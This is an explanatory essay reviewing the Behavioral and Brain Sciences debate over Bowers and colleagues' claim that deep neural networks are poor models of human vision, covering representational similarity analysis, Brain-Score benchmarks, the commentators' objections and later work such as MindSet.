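# The commentaries on "Deep problems with neural network models of human vision" and the authors' reply

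## What the target article claimed and who answered it

A deep neural network (DNN) is a computer model with many layers of simple units that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In vision, the usual task is to name the object in a photograph. Most of the networks in this dispute learned to do this from ImageNet, a dataset of over a million labelled photographs. In 2017, the last year of the annual ImageNet competition, 29 of the 38 competing teams scored above 95 per cent, which is as accurate as people or better on the same images. Meanwhile, neuroscientists had begun to compare the networks' internal activity with recordings from the brains of monkeys and people. The results were good enough that several research groups called DNNs the best current models of human vision.

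Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject that description in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Their paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes significant and controversial papers, called target articles, each with short commentaries by other researchers and a single response from its authors. The journal accepted this target article on 11 November 2022, so the article's evidence concerns networks from 2022 or earlier. The manuscript went online on 1 December, and the 29 commentaries and the response followed on 6 December 2023.

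The same thirteen people signed the article and the response. Gaurav Malhotra, the second author, was then a research fellow at the University of Bristol who combined computational models with behavioural experiments. He led or co-wrote several of the studies the article relies on, including both pixel experiments described below.

### Two kinds of experiment

The case for DNNs rested on three findings. DNNs classify photographs more accurately than any other kind of model, they best predict which objects people will misidentify, and they best predict brain activity in single-cell recordings and fMRI scans.

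Bowers and colleagues mostly accept the scores but dispute the inference from a good score to a shared mechanism. They distinguish two ways of testing a model. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, researchers show the model and a person or monkey a varied set of images and measure how well the model predicts the responses. The score averages over everything that varies, such as category, size, colour, texture and pose. Their main example is Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks vision models on brain and behaviour benchmarks. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one chosen feature and compare the responses across conditions. To find out how far people rely on shape, for instance, an experimenter can show the same objects as colour photographs and as line drawings. Adults classify the drawings just as quickly, which suggests that they rely mainly on shape. An average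 score over mixed photographs could not have shown this, because features are correlated in natural images. Faces, for example, tend to share colour and texture as well as shape.

The underlying point is that correlation does not establish cause. The authors borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though it has no spring or gears. Watching the two faces for another month would only make the prediction look more secure. A controlled experiment, such as taking out the digital clock's battery, would immediately expose the difference.

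Such an experiment comes closer to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false. Many wrong models could predict responses to mixed photographs fairly well, so passing that test is only weak evidence that a model is right. Bowers and colleagues also argue that such experiments are more useful for improving models. If a network labels pictures by texture where people go by shape, a modeller knows what to work on. Prediction scores are instead compared with a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get given how much the human or brain data vary. A modeller can't tell from the size of the shortfall whether to change the training images, the architecture or the learning rule.

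"Deep problems with neural network models of human vision" uses experiments to argue that a model can behave like human vision on thousands of images and still work differently. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added single pixels, or small clouds of pixels, to photographs so that the pixels correlated with the picture's category. A network could then learn the categories from either the photographed objects or the pixels. The networks relied on the pixels, even when a person could barely see the one pixel that mattered. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it gives the network the right answer in a way that people do not use.

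This result shows that a DNN will take a shortcut when someone plants one. But it leaves a gap in the argument, because a network that classifies by stray pixels might do badly on the comparisons with brains, in which case those comparisons would be working as intended. Closing the gap required examining how the comparisons work.

### Representational similarity analysis

A brain and a network have no units in common, so nobody can match them cell by cell without further assumptions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing distances:

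1. Show both systems the same set of images.
2. Record the activity that each image produces in each system, as a list of numbers.
3. Within each system, compute the distance between the lists for every pair of images. The resulting table is that system's representational dissimilarity matrix.
4. Correlate the two tables. The correlation is the RSA score.

An invented example shows what the score leaves out. Two systems each place images of a cat, a dog and a car on a number line. One responds to shape and puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1 and the car at 5. The other responds only to the position of a small dot added to each image, and puts the cat at 10, the dog at 12 and the car at 20.

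| Pair | Distance by shape | Distance by dot position |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 2 |
| cat and car | 5 | 10 |
| dog and car | 4 | 8 |

Every distance in the right-hand column is exactly twice the one beside it, so the two columns correlate perfectly and the RSA score is 1, even though the systems have no feature in common. But the score depends on where the dots are placed. Swapping the dots on the dog and the car changes the dot distances to 10, 2 and 8 and lowers the correlation to about −0.85, although each system still responds to exactly what it did before.

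Dujmović, Bowers, Adolfi and Malhotra (2022) did much the same with real networks and real recordings, taken from single cells in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage in the brain's pathway for object recognition. As Bowers and colleagues describe the study, the team trained some networks on the photographs that the monkeys had seen, adding to each a patch of pixels whose location revealed the category. In one condition, categories that were far apart in the monkey recordings also had patches that were far apart; in others, this relation was reversed or absent. For comparison, the team took networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet and tuned them on the same photographs without patches.

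With the favourable layout, the networks that relied on patches matched the RSA scores of the normally trained ones, according to the main text (the graph's caption has the slightly weaker "approached"). With other layouts, the scores fell. As a check, the team also tested networks that had never trained with patches, and the location of the patches made no difference to their scores. The effect therefore came from what the networks had learned to use, and the mere presence of patches in the test images cannot explain it.

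The study shows that a network can reach a respectable RSA score against a monkey's brain while using a feature that the monkey does not use, so the score alone cannot show whether the two rely on the same feature. It does not show that ordinary networks get their scores this way, because the experimenters arranged the patches using the monkey data, and nobody supposes that ImageNet contains such an arrangement. However, the authors point to a confound (a feature that varies together with the one of interest) that exists outside the laboratory. In natural photographs, texture varies with shape, and DNNs often rely on texture. Whether this accounts for much of the published agreement between networks and brains remained open.

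Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) gave further grounds for caution about RSA. They repeated the comparison between networks and human fMRI with a more powerful design and new images. They found high scores for familiar objects only between early network layers and the first visual area of the cortex, and no high scores for unfamiliar objects at any layer.

### "Almost no results from psychological research"

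Bowers and colleagues also give a reason to expect that networks and human vision reach similar scores through different mechanisms. Engineers optimise most of these networks for one goal, correct classification, whereas human vision evolved through successive changes to older structures, under different pressures at different times. They cite simulations by Lehman and Stanley (2011), who evolved virtual robots under two regimes. The first rewarded the robots that walked furthest, and the second rewarded any robot that behaved unlike the rest. The second group walked further, though nobody had selected them for walking. The simulations did not involve vision, and Bowers and colleagues concede that such considerations cannot rule out that DNNs are good models, or even the best available, so controlled experiments have to decide.

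Their reading of those experiments is that DNNs account for "almost no results from psychological research". A long catalogue of discrepancies follows, of which three give the flavour:

- Ask people whether the upper of two short vertical lines sits to the left or the right of the lower one. A square drawn around the lines makes the task much harder. Further squares beside the first make it easier again, apparently because the squares now form a group of their own and leave the lines to stand out. Standard DNNs do not reproduce this recovery, which psychologists call uncrowding.
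- Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) taught people to identify simple figures made of parts. People rarely mistook a figure for a variant in which one part had moved from above its neighbour to below it. They often accepted a variant that differed more in its pixels but kept every such relation. Malhotra and colleagues (2021) trained DNNs on figures of this kind, and the networks confused the original with both variants.
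- Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained standard DNNs to sort about a million images of random static into a thousand arbitrary categories. The networks managed it. People have nothing like this capacity to memorise noise.

The target article acknowledges some similarities between the networks and human vision. Jacob and colleagues (2021) had reported four, but the article disputes the importance of each. One concerns Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting value. The networks followed this law for line length but not for image intensity.

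The slogan that DNNs "account for almost no results" combines two situations that should be kept separate. Researchers had tested DNNs on some phenomena, and the networks had failed. Few researchers had tested them on others, such as most visual illusions, the constancy of perceived colour under changing light, and the disorders that follow brain damage. "Deep problems with neural network models of human vision" does discuss the second group in its own section, under a heading that calls for more study before any conclusion. Experiments had documented serious failures by 2022, but the slogan makes them sound more numerous than they were.

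### The commentators

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replied to all 29 commentaries. They found that everyone seemed to give psychology an important role in building better models, and that nearly everyone, themselves included, expected DNNs to play an important part too. They list disagreements about what models are for, how to measure the correspondence between networks and people, how valuable the alternatives are, and how much marketing hype has entered the literature.

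Some commentators backed the article and wanted to go further. Thomas Bever, Noam Chomsky and two fellow linguists extended the case to language, where they expect DNNs to be largely useless as psychological models. Moshe Gur thought the authors were too lenient in accepting the basic design of a DNN as a fair simulation of the visual system. He argued that its units have almost nothing in common with neurons. Philip Kellman and colleagues reported their own experiments, in which networks trained on abstract relations, such as whether a point lies inside a closed outline, dropped to chance accuracy on new displays. Joseph German and Robert Jacobs proposed a different family of models, which learn to generate examples of a category under a tight limit on capacity. Two other pairs of commentators accepted the criticisms and asked modellers to look beyond object recognition. Marcin Koculak and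 Michał Wierzchoń wanted them to consider conscious experience, and Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo wanted them to consider mental imagery.

A second group of commentators agreed that the models had these faults but disagreed about the remedy. Katherine Hermann and colleagues blamed the training task, and proposed having networks learn by moving through a world and handling objects before researchers abandon the architecture. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre reported that the mismatch between networks and people was growing as networks became more accurate, and recommended better training data and objectives. Barton Anderson, Katherine Storrs and Roland Fleming shared the dislike of benchmarks but asked where good hypotheses would come from, and argued that networks that learn without labels can supply some. Aedan Li and Marieke Mur also wanted behavioural experiments, but in far more realistic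 settings than the usual laboratory task. Keerthi Chandran and colleagues proposed training networks directly on data from perception experiments. Conor Houghton and colleagues, writing about language models, agreed that these are poor models of human processing but valued them as research tools. Hause Lin, whose position was somewhat different, urged researchers to value explanation and prediction equally.

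The critics objected to the argument itself. Jelmer de Vries and colleagues, who study colour, called the article's picture of separate brain pathways for colour and shape outdated, and pointed to controlled experiments on DNNs that the authors had left out. Tal Golan and fourteen co-authors replied that DNNs are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks refutes only those networks. Bradley Love and Robert Mok held that a model of object recognition must first be able to recognise objects, and that it can account for the details of laboratory findings later. James DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build Brain-Score, complained that the authors had attacked the leading models without producing a better one. DiCarlo's group had already begun to turn the psychologists' experiments into new benchmarks.

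## Brain-Score and the defence of benchmarks and prediction

Schrimpf and colleagues, who made Brain-Score, had set out their approach before the target article appeared. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020) proposed treating every working model as a hypothesis about the brain, testing it against all the experimental results, dropping the less accurate models and improving the rest. Schrimpf and colleagues did not require a model to be simple or easy to explain, and they thought a "merely" accurate model would already be useful.

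### How a model gets its score

Brain-Score's results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes three groups of columns. The neural columns show how well a model matches recordings from four areas in the brain's object-recognition pathway: V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The behavioural columns compare the model's classifications with those of people or monkeys. The engineering columns contain measures such as ImageNet accuracy and do not count towards the final score.

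The neural columns rely mainly on neural predictivity, which is how well a weighted sum of a network's unit activities predicts recorded brain activity. For a single neuron, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Show the network the images that the monkey saw, and record the activities a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on of the units in one layer.
2. Using some of the images, find the weights that bring the sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … as close as possible to the neuron's responses.
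3. Use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Divide the result by the noise ceiling.

Brain-Score's documentation page *Benchmarks* gives the example of a model that scores 0.8 on data with a ceiling of 0.8. The model's final score is 1, and a raw score of 0.4 on the same data would become 0.5.

Unlike RSA, neural predictivity involves fitting a regression that predicts a neuron's activity from the units in a network layer, which may number in the thousands. The regression can give a large weight to any unit whose activity happens to correlate with the neuron's, even if the network doesn't use that unit to classify the object.

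### The article's complaints

Bowers and colleagues thought the data were too limited to support the claims people based on them. Brain-Score's measure of how well models match IT depended on five studies, which together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. V1 had two benchmarks, and models' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. A compact network, mobilenet_v2_0.75_192, ranked in the top 10 on one (0.783) and outside the top 110 on the other (0.245). Bowers and colleagues concluded that averaging the two scores was not a sound way to decide which model predicts V1 best.

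A low correlation does not show that either benchmark is bad, because they might measure different properties of V1. A good model would then have to do well on both, and this network's average of about 0.51 would not describe its performance on either.

The article also objected to averaging within a benchmark, because this discards the comparisons between conditions that made the experiments controlled. In one of the IT studies, Majaj and colleagues (2015) varied the size, position and orientation of objects and placed them on unrelated backgrounds. Brain-Score averaged over these variations to give each model a single number. It did the same with a behavioural study by Geirhos and colleagues (2021), which compared conditions such as photographs and line drawings to test hypotheses about how networks classify.

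Other things can also raise a score. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) found that even untrained networks, which cannot identify anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Elmoznino and Bonner (2022) found that predictions improved with a network's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which its activity varies. This held after they controlled for training, layer depth and the number of units in the layer. A regression can fit more things when its inputs vary in more independent ways, which may account for part of a high score. In the authors' unpublished work, networks that relied on patches of pixels predicted far more of the activity in macaque IT when the test images contained the patches, whatever their layout.

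### The defence, and six papers

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) argued mainly for a common test. On an open platform, any researcher can submit a model, add a benchmark, or look up the experiments on which the leading models do worst. They did not claim that any current model was perfect, and they pointed out that Brain-Score had helped to reveal the faults. They agreed that the rankings depend on the choice of data and metric, and were willing to support different weightings for people with different interests, but they saw no alternative to open comparison.

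DiCarlo and colleagues also criticised the psychologists' stimuli. Specially drawn figures, such as those used to study illusory contours, let an experimenter state a clear hypothesis, but they cover "a near-zero fraction of image space". DiCarlo and colleagues doubted that many small explanations based on such figures would add up to a general model of vision, and cited Allen Newell, who had made a similar complaint about psychology in 1973. The point about image space is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, so photographs cover a near-zero fraction too. A better argument would be that photographs resemble what people normally see. Even so, psychologists choose their figures because rival theories predict different responses to them, not because the figures are a representative sample.

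DiCarlo and colleagues then offered to absorb the criticism. Any pattern of behaviour, they argued, can become a benchmark, and they had started with the article's own examples. They reported on six papers:

- They had turned one, by Baker and Elder (2022), into a working benchmark, and some DNNs came within the noise ceiling of the human data.
- Two had tested networks without any human comparison: a later version of the study in which networks memorised random static, and a study by Puebla and Bowers (2022) of whether networks can tell if two shapes are the same. DiCarlo and colleagues held that these gave no empirical support to a claim about human behaviour, though somebody could collect the human data.
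- Three contained human data, such as reaction times, that DNNs had no standard way of predicting. Two of these were about whether people detect an object before they can categorise it, and the third was about crowding.

The complaint about missing human data is correct, but it is hard to imagine that people could memorise a million pictures of static. As for the other three papers, a model that makes no prediction about a phenomenon does not yet account for it, which is close to what the article had said. The status report is therefore better evidence of willingness than of success.

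In their response, the authors wrote that they were surprised the commentary did not answer their central objection, that confounds might be producing the good predictions. The commentary never mentions confounds. They also denied opposing open, shared tests. They objected to prediction-based experiments, and were building MindSet, an open suite of controlled experiments. They welcomed the new Baker and Elder benchmark on the condition that Brain-Score assess how well a model explains the effect of each manipulation and stop ranking models by overall accuracy.

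### The dispute over Baker and Elder

Baker and Elder had tested whether people and networks recognise an object by the arrangement of its parts. They altered silhouettes to disrupt the overall shape while keeping the local detail much the same, for instance by mirroring the top part of an animal and leaving the bottom part alone. People became much worse at naming the objects, but the networks' performance hardly changed. Baker and Elder used VGG-19, ResNet-50, a CORnet network and a vision transformer, which differ a good deal in design, and concluded that "while humans rely profoundly on configural cues, networks do not". Yet DiCarlo and colleagues reported that some models matched the human data to within its noise.

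Averaging could produce a contradiction of this kind. Here is an invented case:

| | Intact shapes | Scrambled shapes | Average | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| Model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The model has exactly the same average accuracy as people, but it differs sharply from them in whether scrambling the shape matters, which is the only question the experiment was designed to answer.

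This probably doesn't explain the real disagreement, though. Brain-Score now has two benchmarks from the study, for "fragmented" and "Frankenstein" shapes. Both have "accuracy delta" in their names, so the score presumably compares the drop in accuracy, and the model in the table would do very badly on it. If DiCarlo and colleagues already scored models this way in 2023, averaging does not explain their result.

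Both reports may be true. Baker and Elder tested four networks, whereas researchers had submitted more than 200 to Brain-Score by late 2022, and DiCarlo and colleagues do not name the ones that succeeded. A network can also be "within the noise ceiling" and still differ visibly from the human average. DiCarlo and colleagues estimated the ceiling by resampling the human data, so the more those data vary, the larger the difference can be. And a network could lose accuracy on the altered shapes for a different reason than people do, such as an odd contour where the two halves meet. Testing that would take another controlled experiment.

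### Prediction and explanation

Few commentators engaged with the distinction between prediction-based and controlled experiments. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) called it a false dichotomy in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. Both sorts of experiment test what a model predicts. In a controlled experiment, researchers ask a specific question, but they choose it based on their theory, and the answer may have little to do with how vision works on a cluttered street. Large sets of natural images let researchers compare many models under realistic conditions, but the results may be inconclusive because the images weren't designed to distinguish between mechanisms. Golan and colleagues saw a range of possible tests between these extremes and wanted models that do well across the whole range.

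The authors doubted that anything lies in between. They argued that an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or it doesn't, whether it uses photographs or line drawings. They added that the two discoveries that Golan and colleagues credited with improving networks, the reliance on texture and the weakness against adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a network), both came from controlled experiments. This is a good reply, but Golan and colleagues also mention controversial stimuli, which are images generated so that two models disagree about them. Human judgements of these images can count heavily against one of the models, even though the researcher has not isolated any feature such as shape or colour. Experiments of this kind seem a reasonable candidate for the middle of the range.

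Others defended prediction more generally. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, treated the two as separate virtues that a theory can have in different amounts. Darwin's theory of evolution, for example, explains a great deal but predicts rather little. Lin thought that models that predict accurately could help check whether explanations from the laboratory matter outside it, and expected the article to prompt work that reconciles explanation and prediction. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos wanted both. They wrote that an "explanation without prediction cannot be trusted" and that prediction alone brings no understanding.

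The authors replied that they had never proposed explanation without prediction. A model tested in a controlled experiment has to predict how people's responses will change from one condition to another. If it succeeds, the design of the experiment gives some idea why, which a score on mixed photographs cannot do. They took Lin's example of evolution as support, since nobody would discard the theory because its predictions are modest.

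They also questioned how good the predictions are. DNNs do well when the test images resemble the training images, and much worse when they do not. The authors cited the low RSA scores for unfamiliar objects and the same-different task, where DNNs succeed only if the test shapes look like the ones they trained on. They applied a similar standard to controlled experiments. When a DNN reproduces a known psychological effect, it predicts only that the effect will appear again with similar people and images. DNNs have rarely made a surprising prediction that an experiment later confirmed.

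Two commentaries supported the authors more directly. Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023), in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior*, reported the same gap between prediction and explanation in several other areas of behavioural research. They considered it unavoidable when researchers fit a large model with few theoretical commitments to a limited sample of very noisy behaviour. Walter Veit and Heather Browning drew on the philosophical idea of multiple realisation, that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, as with flight in birds and aeroplanes. If vision is like this, a match in ability between a network and a brain is only weak evidence that they work alike, and researchers need controlled experiments to test whether they do.

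Nobody in this exchange held that prediction was the whole aim of the science, but they disagreed about what should come first. Schrimpf and colleagues were content to get accurate models first and understand them afterwards, while Bowers and colleagues doubted that the accuracy meant much until someone had ruled out the confounds.

### What happened to the benchmarks after 2023

Brain-Score moved towards the psychologists. Its developers say that they want to adopt many, ideally all, of the field's experimental benchmarks, and that one purpose is to falsify models. Brain-Score (2024) ran a competition for new benchmarks with a $10,000 prize pool. One track rewarded benchmarks that exposed models' failures to predict behaviour. The platform has since added several studies that use stimuli from psychological experiments, including Baker and Elder's and a set listed as BMD2024. Each benchmark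 still returns a single score between 0 and 1. If that score measures the difference between experimental conditions, as the names of the Baker and Elder benchmarks suggest, it meets much of the authors' requirement. But the score counts towards a ranking in which a model can make up for failing one experiment by doing well on others.

Malhotra and Bowers addressed confounds more directly in a 2024 conference poster, which reported that the backgrounds of the images, more than the objects, drove Brain-Score's predictions for V4 and IT. This matters more than the pixel experiments because the confound was already in the images and did not have to be planted. The result comes from a poster by two of the article's own authors. Neurons in these areas may well respond to backgrounds, so a model that predicts those responses has got something right, but that success is not evidence about how the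 brain recognises objects.

Other researchers found that the scores do not separate models well. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* had already noted that networks with very different architectures get similar scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports the same for a broad range of recent vision models, using fMRI recordings of people watching natural videos. The study used the spread of scores across the human subjects to decide when two models were effectively equivalent, and found that many distinct models were. However, benchmarks can at least detect when models are becoming less like primate vision, which is part of what DiCarlo and colleagues had promised. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used three benchmarks to show that networks' agreement with primate vision has levelled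 off, and in some cases fallen, as the networks have reached or passed human accuracy.

MindSet took longer than the response suggested. *Introducing the MindSet benchmark for comparing DNNs to human vision* (Biscione, Yin and colleagues, 2024) described the plan and used one network as a demonstration. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) presented the full version, which they call a toolbox, in *MindSet*. The March 2026 revision of that paper provides images and code for 30 psychological findings and reports tests of 15 networks on nine of them. Thirteen of the 15 networks had high Brain-Scores, and two of those were at the top of both the neural and the behavioural rankings at the time. Ten of the paper's twelve authors had co-written the target article.

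The results were mixed. The networks behaved as if they filled in the hidden part of a shape, as people do. They were also more sensitive to changes that survive a shift in viewpoint, such as a straight edge becoming curved, than to changes in the degree of curvature. Biscione and colleagues tested illusions by attaching a small extra network, called a decoder, to a layer of the DNN. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it, the decoder first learned to report the size of a circle in scrambled displays where no illusion occurs. When the team then showed it the real illusion, only some of its estimates shifted in the human direction. Most networks showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, although some estimates were ten times the actual size. The networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer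 illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line change its apparent length. They also lacked people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. People name three sets of altered pictures, such as drawings made of dots, with over 90 per cent accuracy, and no network came close to that level.

This is a better record than "almost no results from psychological research", but it probably overstates how well the networks did. The main results for each network come from the layer that showed the largest effect, and some of the similarities broke down under closer analysis. Biscione and colleagues have no doubt that somebody can build DNNs that pass many of these tests, and they describe their own analyses as superficial.

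MindSet also includes no human data for its 30 experiments, although DiCarlo and colleagues had asked for such data. Biscione and colleagues agree that the data would be useful, but argue that the effects are robust and well known, so a model can already pass or fail. They also worry that supplying one human dataset per experiment would lead researchers to compete to fit it.

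## Must a model of vision recognise photographs?

Brain-Score can only test image-computable models, which can take any image, including a photograph, as input and produce an output. DNNs are image-computable, but most models that psychologists have built are not. Some recognise simple line drawings, and others exist only as diagrams or verbal theories. Several commentators thought that not being image-computable ruled these models out.

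### Competence first

Love and Mok argued most bluntly that every model of object recognition should have to label photographs, now that DNNs can. Love remembered graduate students in the late 1990s guessing when a computer would be able to do this, with answers that ranged from a hundred years to never. Love and Mok thought that once a model can do its task, researchers can ask how well it matches human behaviour and brain activity. They compared worrying about fine distinctions from the laboratory before then to worrying about the tint of a car's windows when the car has no engine.

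Love and Mok took their title from Allen Newell's 1973 essay, which DiCarlo and colleagues had also cited. Newell feared that psychologists' clever experiments would never add up to a coherent account of the mind. Love and Mok expected some laboratory findings to prove fundamental to vision and others irrelevant, and they doubted that anyone could tell which were which without a model that already recognises objects. They also saw little point in falsifying models already known to be incomplete, and preferred to ask which model is most probable given all the data. The authors replied that the answer depends on which data are included. If the main psychological findings were included, models that cannot recognise photographs would often be the most probable.

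Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning*, likewise held that models that cannot scale up to images "are not worth evaluating", but thought much less of DNNs. In Spratling's view, current DNNs had such gross defects that it was too early to compare them with psychology in fine detail. They should first cope with changed viewing conditions, reject objects of a kind they never trained on, reject images that show no object, and resist adversarial images. Researchers should run all these tests on the same model, because improving its performance on one may worsen it on another. For example, a network that gets better at rejecting unfamiliar categories will probably also reject unusual members of familiar ones. By this standard DNNs had not passed the competence test either, which weakens the contrast that Love and Mok wanted to draw.

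Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, valued DNNs for their generality. A network trained on a good mixture of natural scenes can label objects in entirely new ones. Psychologists' models are usually narrow, and a model that explains crowding typically does not explain filling in, the process that hides the eye's blind spot from us. They thought that returning to hand-built models would be "regressive". Bowers et al. replied that current DNNs explain neither crowding nor filling in.

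### Two models that cannot read photographs

The authors rejected the requirement that a model of vision recognise photographs. In their view, processing photographs makes a system look like a visual system but does not make it a good model of human vision. They would accept a model if it explained important findings, and they listed many models that do so with simple inputs.

One is JIM, a neural network that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It recognises line drawings, and it implements Biederman's theory that people represent an object as a set of parts and the relations between them. JIM and its successors account for people's sensitivity to these relations, which DNNs lack. Hummel, one of the target article's thirteen authors, designed JIM with this theory in mind, so its success is less surprising than that of a model built for another purpose would be.

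Another is adaptive resonance theory, a family of networks from Stephen Grossberg and colleagues that learn new visual categories quickly without losing old ones. This is difficult because a network that changes readily with each new example tends to overwrite what it learned before, while one that resists change cannot learn anything new. Grossberg's group built other models to explain illusions and the perception of partly hidden objects, and Francis, Manassi and Herzog (2017) extended that work to crowding effects that standard DNNs cannot explain. None of these models can classify a photograph, but Bowers and colleagues claimed that Grossberg's give more insight into human vision than the networks at the top of Brain-Score.

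Psychologists are not the only researchers who use simple inputs. The authors cited Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, a well-known early DNN. Hinton has since worked on designs that represent objects as parts and wholes, because he thinks people represent them this way. These designs cannot yet handle the photographs that ordinary DNNs recognise.

There is a better argument for image-computability than the analogy of the car without an engine. Whoever makes a line drawing has already done part of the visual system's work, by picking out the edges and leaving out the shadows and the background. A theory that starts from the drawing assumes that vision can recover an object's parts from a photograph, and nobody can be sure of that until a model does it. So it seems reasonable to want image-computable models eventually. But the work on relations between parts suggests that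 we can still learn something from a model without this ability.

### A language for hypotheses, and the "current best" models

Golan and colleagues defended DNNs with a mathematical result: neural networks are universal approximators of dynamical systems, which means roughly that some network can imitate any process that unfolds over time, as closely as one likes. Some network could therefore do whatever the brain does when it sees, so no experiment can refute neural networks as a class. They concluded that neural networks are best thought of as a language in which researchers state particular hypotheses. They also appealed to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it keeps generating testable claims and improving. On this view, the article's long list of failures is a sign of health, since each failure gives modellers something to fix. The authors replied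 that they had never taken the failure of particular networks to refute all of them.

The argument also limits what a success is evidence for. If the class of neural networks contains a network for every possible mechanism, some network in it was bound to match any finding that psychologists might report. A match therefore supports the particular network that achieved it, with its architecture, training images and objective, over networks that would have failed, but it doesn't support the class. The class is a language for stating hypotheses, so it can't be the best model of vision, just as algebra can't be the best model of the solar system. JIM and Grossberg's models are neural networks too, so they are hypotheses in the same language.

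When Golan and colleagues defended the phrase "current best", they must therefore have meant a much smaller class, roughly the image-computable networks that researchers have trained. They argued that such a network is easier to refute than a verbal theory because it makes a numerical prediction for any image, and that a model that covers many phenomena is better, other things being equal, than a model that covers one. They also cited the familiar evidence from recognition accuracy, human errors and brain recordings, and added that such networks can predict how long people take to respond. They admitted that the predictions were far from perfect.

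The point about refutation is correct, and the target article depends on it. Bowers and colleagues could compile their list of failures only because DNNs can be tested on a psychologist's figure as readily as on a photograph. But then the failures do count against this smaller class. The condition "other things being equal" is also often not met, because the narrow model often gets its one phenomenon right where the broad one gets it wrong. Confounds may inflate the scores on brain data, and Bowers and colleagues noted that even on Brain-Score, some classical models of V1 predicted the V1 recordings substantially better than DNNs did. Those models must take images as input to be scored there, so preferring image-computable models does not automatically mean preferring DNNs.

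DiCarlo and colleagues argued that, without a better alternative, it was fair to call DNNs the best models available. Wichmann and colleagues asked why anyone should single out DNNs for failing on effects that no other image-computable model explains. The authors answered that this was a very low standard for "best", and referred to the alternatives in their article and response. They still wanted someone to build image-computable DNNs that account for controlled experiments, alongside the other kinds of model.

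Much of this disagreement comes from the lack of a common test. A DNN can process a line drawing, but JIM cannot process a photograph, so the two can be compared only on the figures psychologists use. The specialised models have done better on those, mostly on findings they were built to explain. DNNs win by default on photographs because they have no competitors there. Golan and colleagues conceded that no existing model accounts for both kinds of data.

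### Did the authors want to abandon DNNs?

Several commentators thought the article's authors wanted to abandon deep neural networks (DNNs) as models of human vision. Love and Mok wrote that the article "advocates for jettisoning deep-learning models", and Hermann and colleagues thought the authors took the networks' failures as a reason to abandon DNN architectures. Yovel and Abudarham (2023) titled their commentary *Why psychologists should embrace rather than abandon DNNs*. The article's authors denied that this was their view and found it hard to understand why so many people had read them that way.

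In section 6.1 of the target article, Bowers and colleagues described four approaches to building better models and recommended that researchers consider all of them:

1. Keep the standard DNNs, but change their architecture, learning rules and training environment until they account for the main psychological experiments.
2. "Abandon the DNNs that have been built to support engineering objectives" and design networks around psychological findings, as Grossberg did.
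3. Build models for abilities that current DNNs lack, such as visual reasoning and generalising to images unlike the training set, perhaps by adding machinery for handling symbols.
4. Let evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select networks over many generations, search for designs, and see whether human-like ones emerge.

The charge is therefore wrong as the commentators stated it. Abandonment is one of four options, it applies only to networks built for engineering goals, and the replacement is another neural network. But the word "abandon" does appear, and the authors supported the first option only weakly, as worth trying "if only to highlight how very different approaches are needed". A reader could reasonably conclude that they had little hope for standard DNNs.

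Bowers and colleagues have since written more favourably about DNNs. In their reply to the commentaries, they described their own attempts to make DNNs more human-like with biological constraints and different training. Biscione and colleagues wrote that the failures they found with MindSet do not undermine the importance of DNNs for understanding human vision.

### Proposed repairs

Most of the commentators who accepted the failures wanted to mend the networks, and they looked for the fault in different places.

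Linsley and Serre blamed the training data and objectives. They had built ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network by highlighting the parts of a picture that identify the object. The players' maps cover about a quarter of ImageNet, and they consistently mark the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. The networks often used different features. To recognise a hare, a vision transformer relied on background such as grass, while people concentrated on the animal's head. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less its map of important features correlated with the human one. When Linsley and Serre added the human maps to the training, with a method they call the neural harmonizer, the agreement improved significantly.

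Linsley and Serre inferred that the mismatch comes from the networks' training data and objectives. The result shows that existing architectures can learn to use the features that people use. But a network trained on human maps ought to match them, so a harder test would be whether it reproduces an effect that played no part in its training, such as uncrowding. Linsley and Serre hoped eventually to do without the maps by training networks on generated three-dimensional scenes and finding better objectives.

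Hermann and colleagues blamed the task that networks are trained on. A DNN is flexible enough to learn ImageNet even with randomly shuffled labels, so they would ask what a network was trained to do before judging its behaviour. Texture may be enough to label a chair, but sitting on it requires knowing its shape and position, so they wanted networks to learn by acting in a world.

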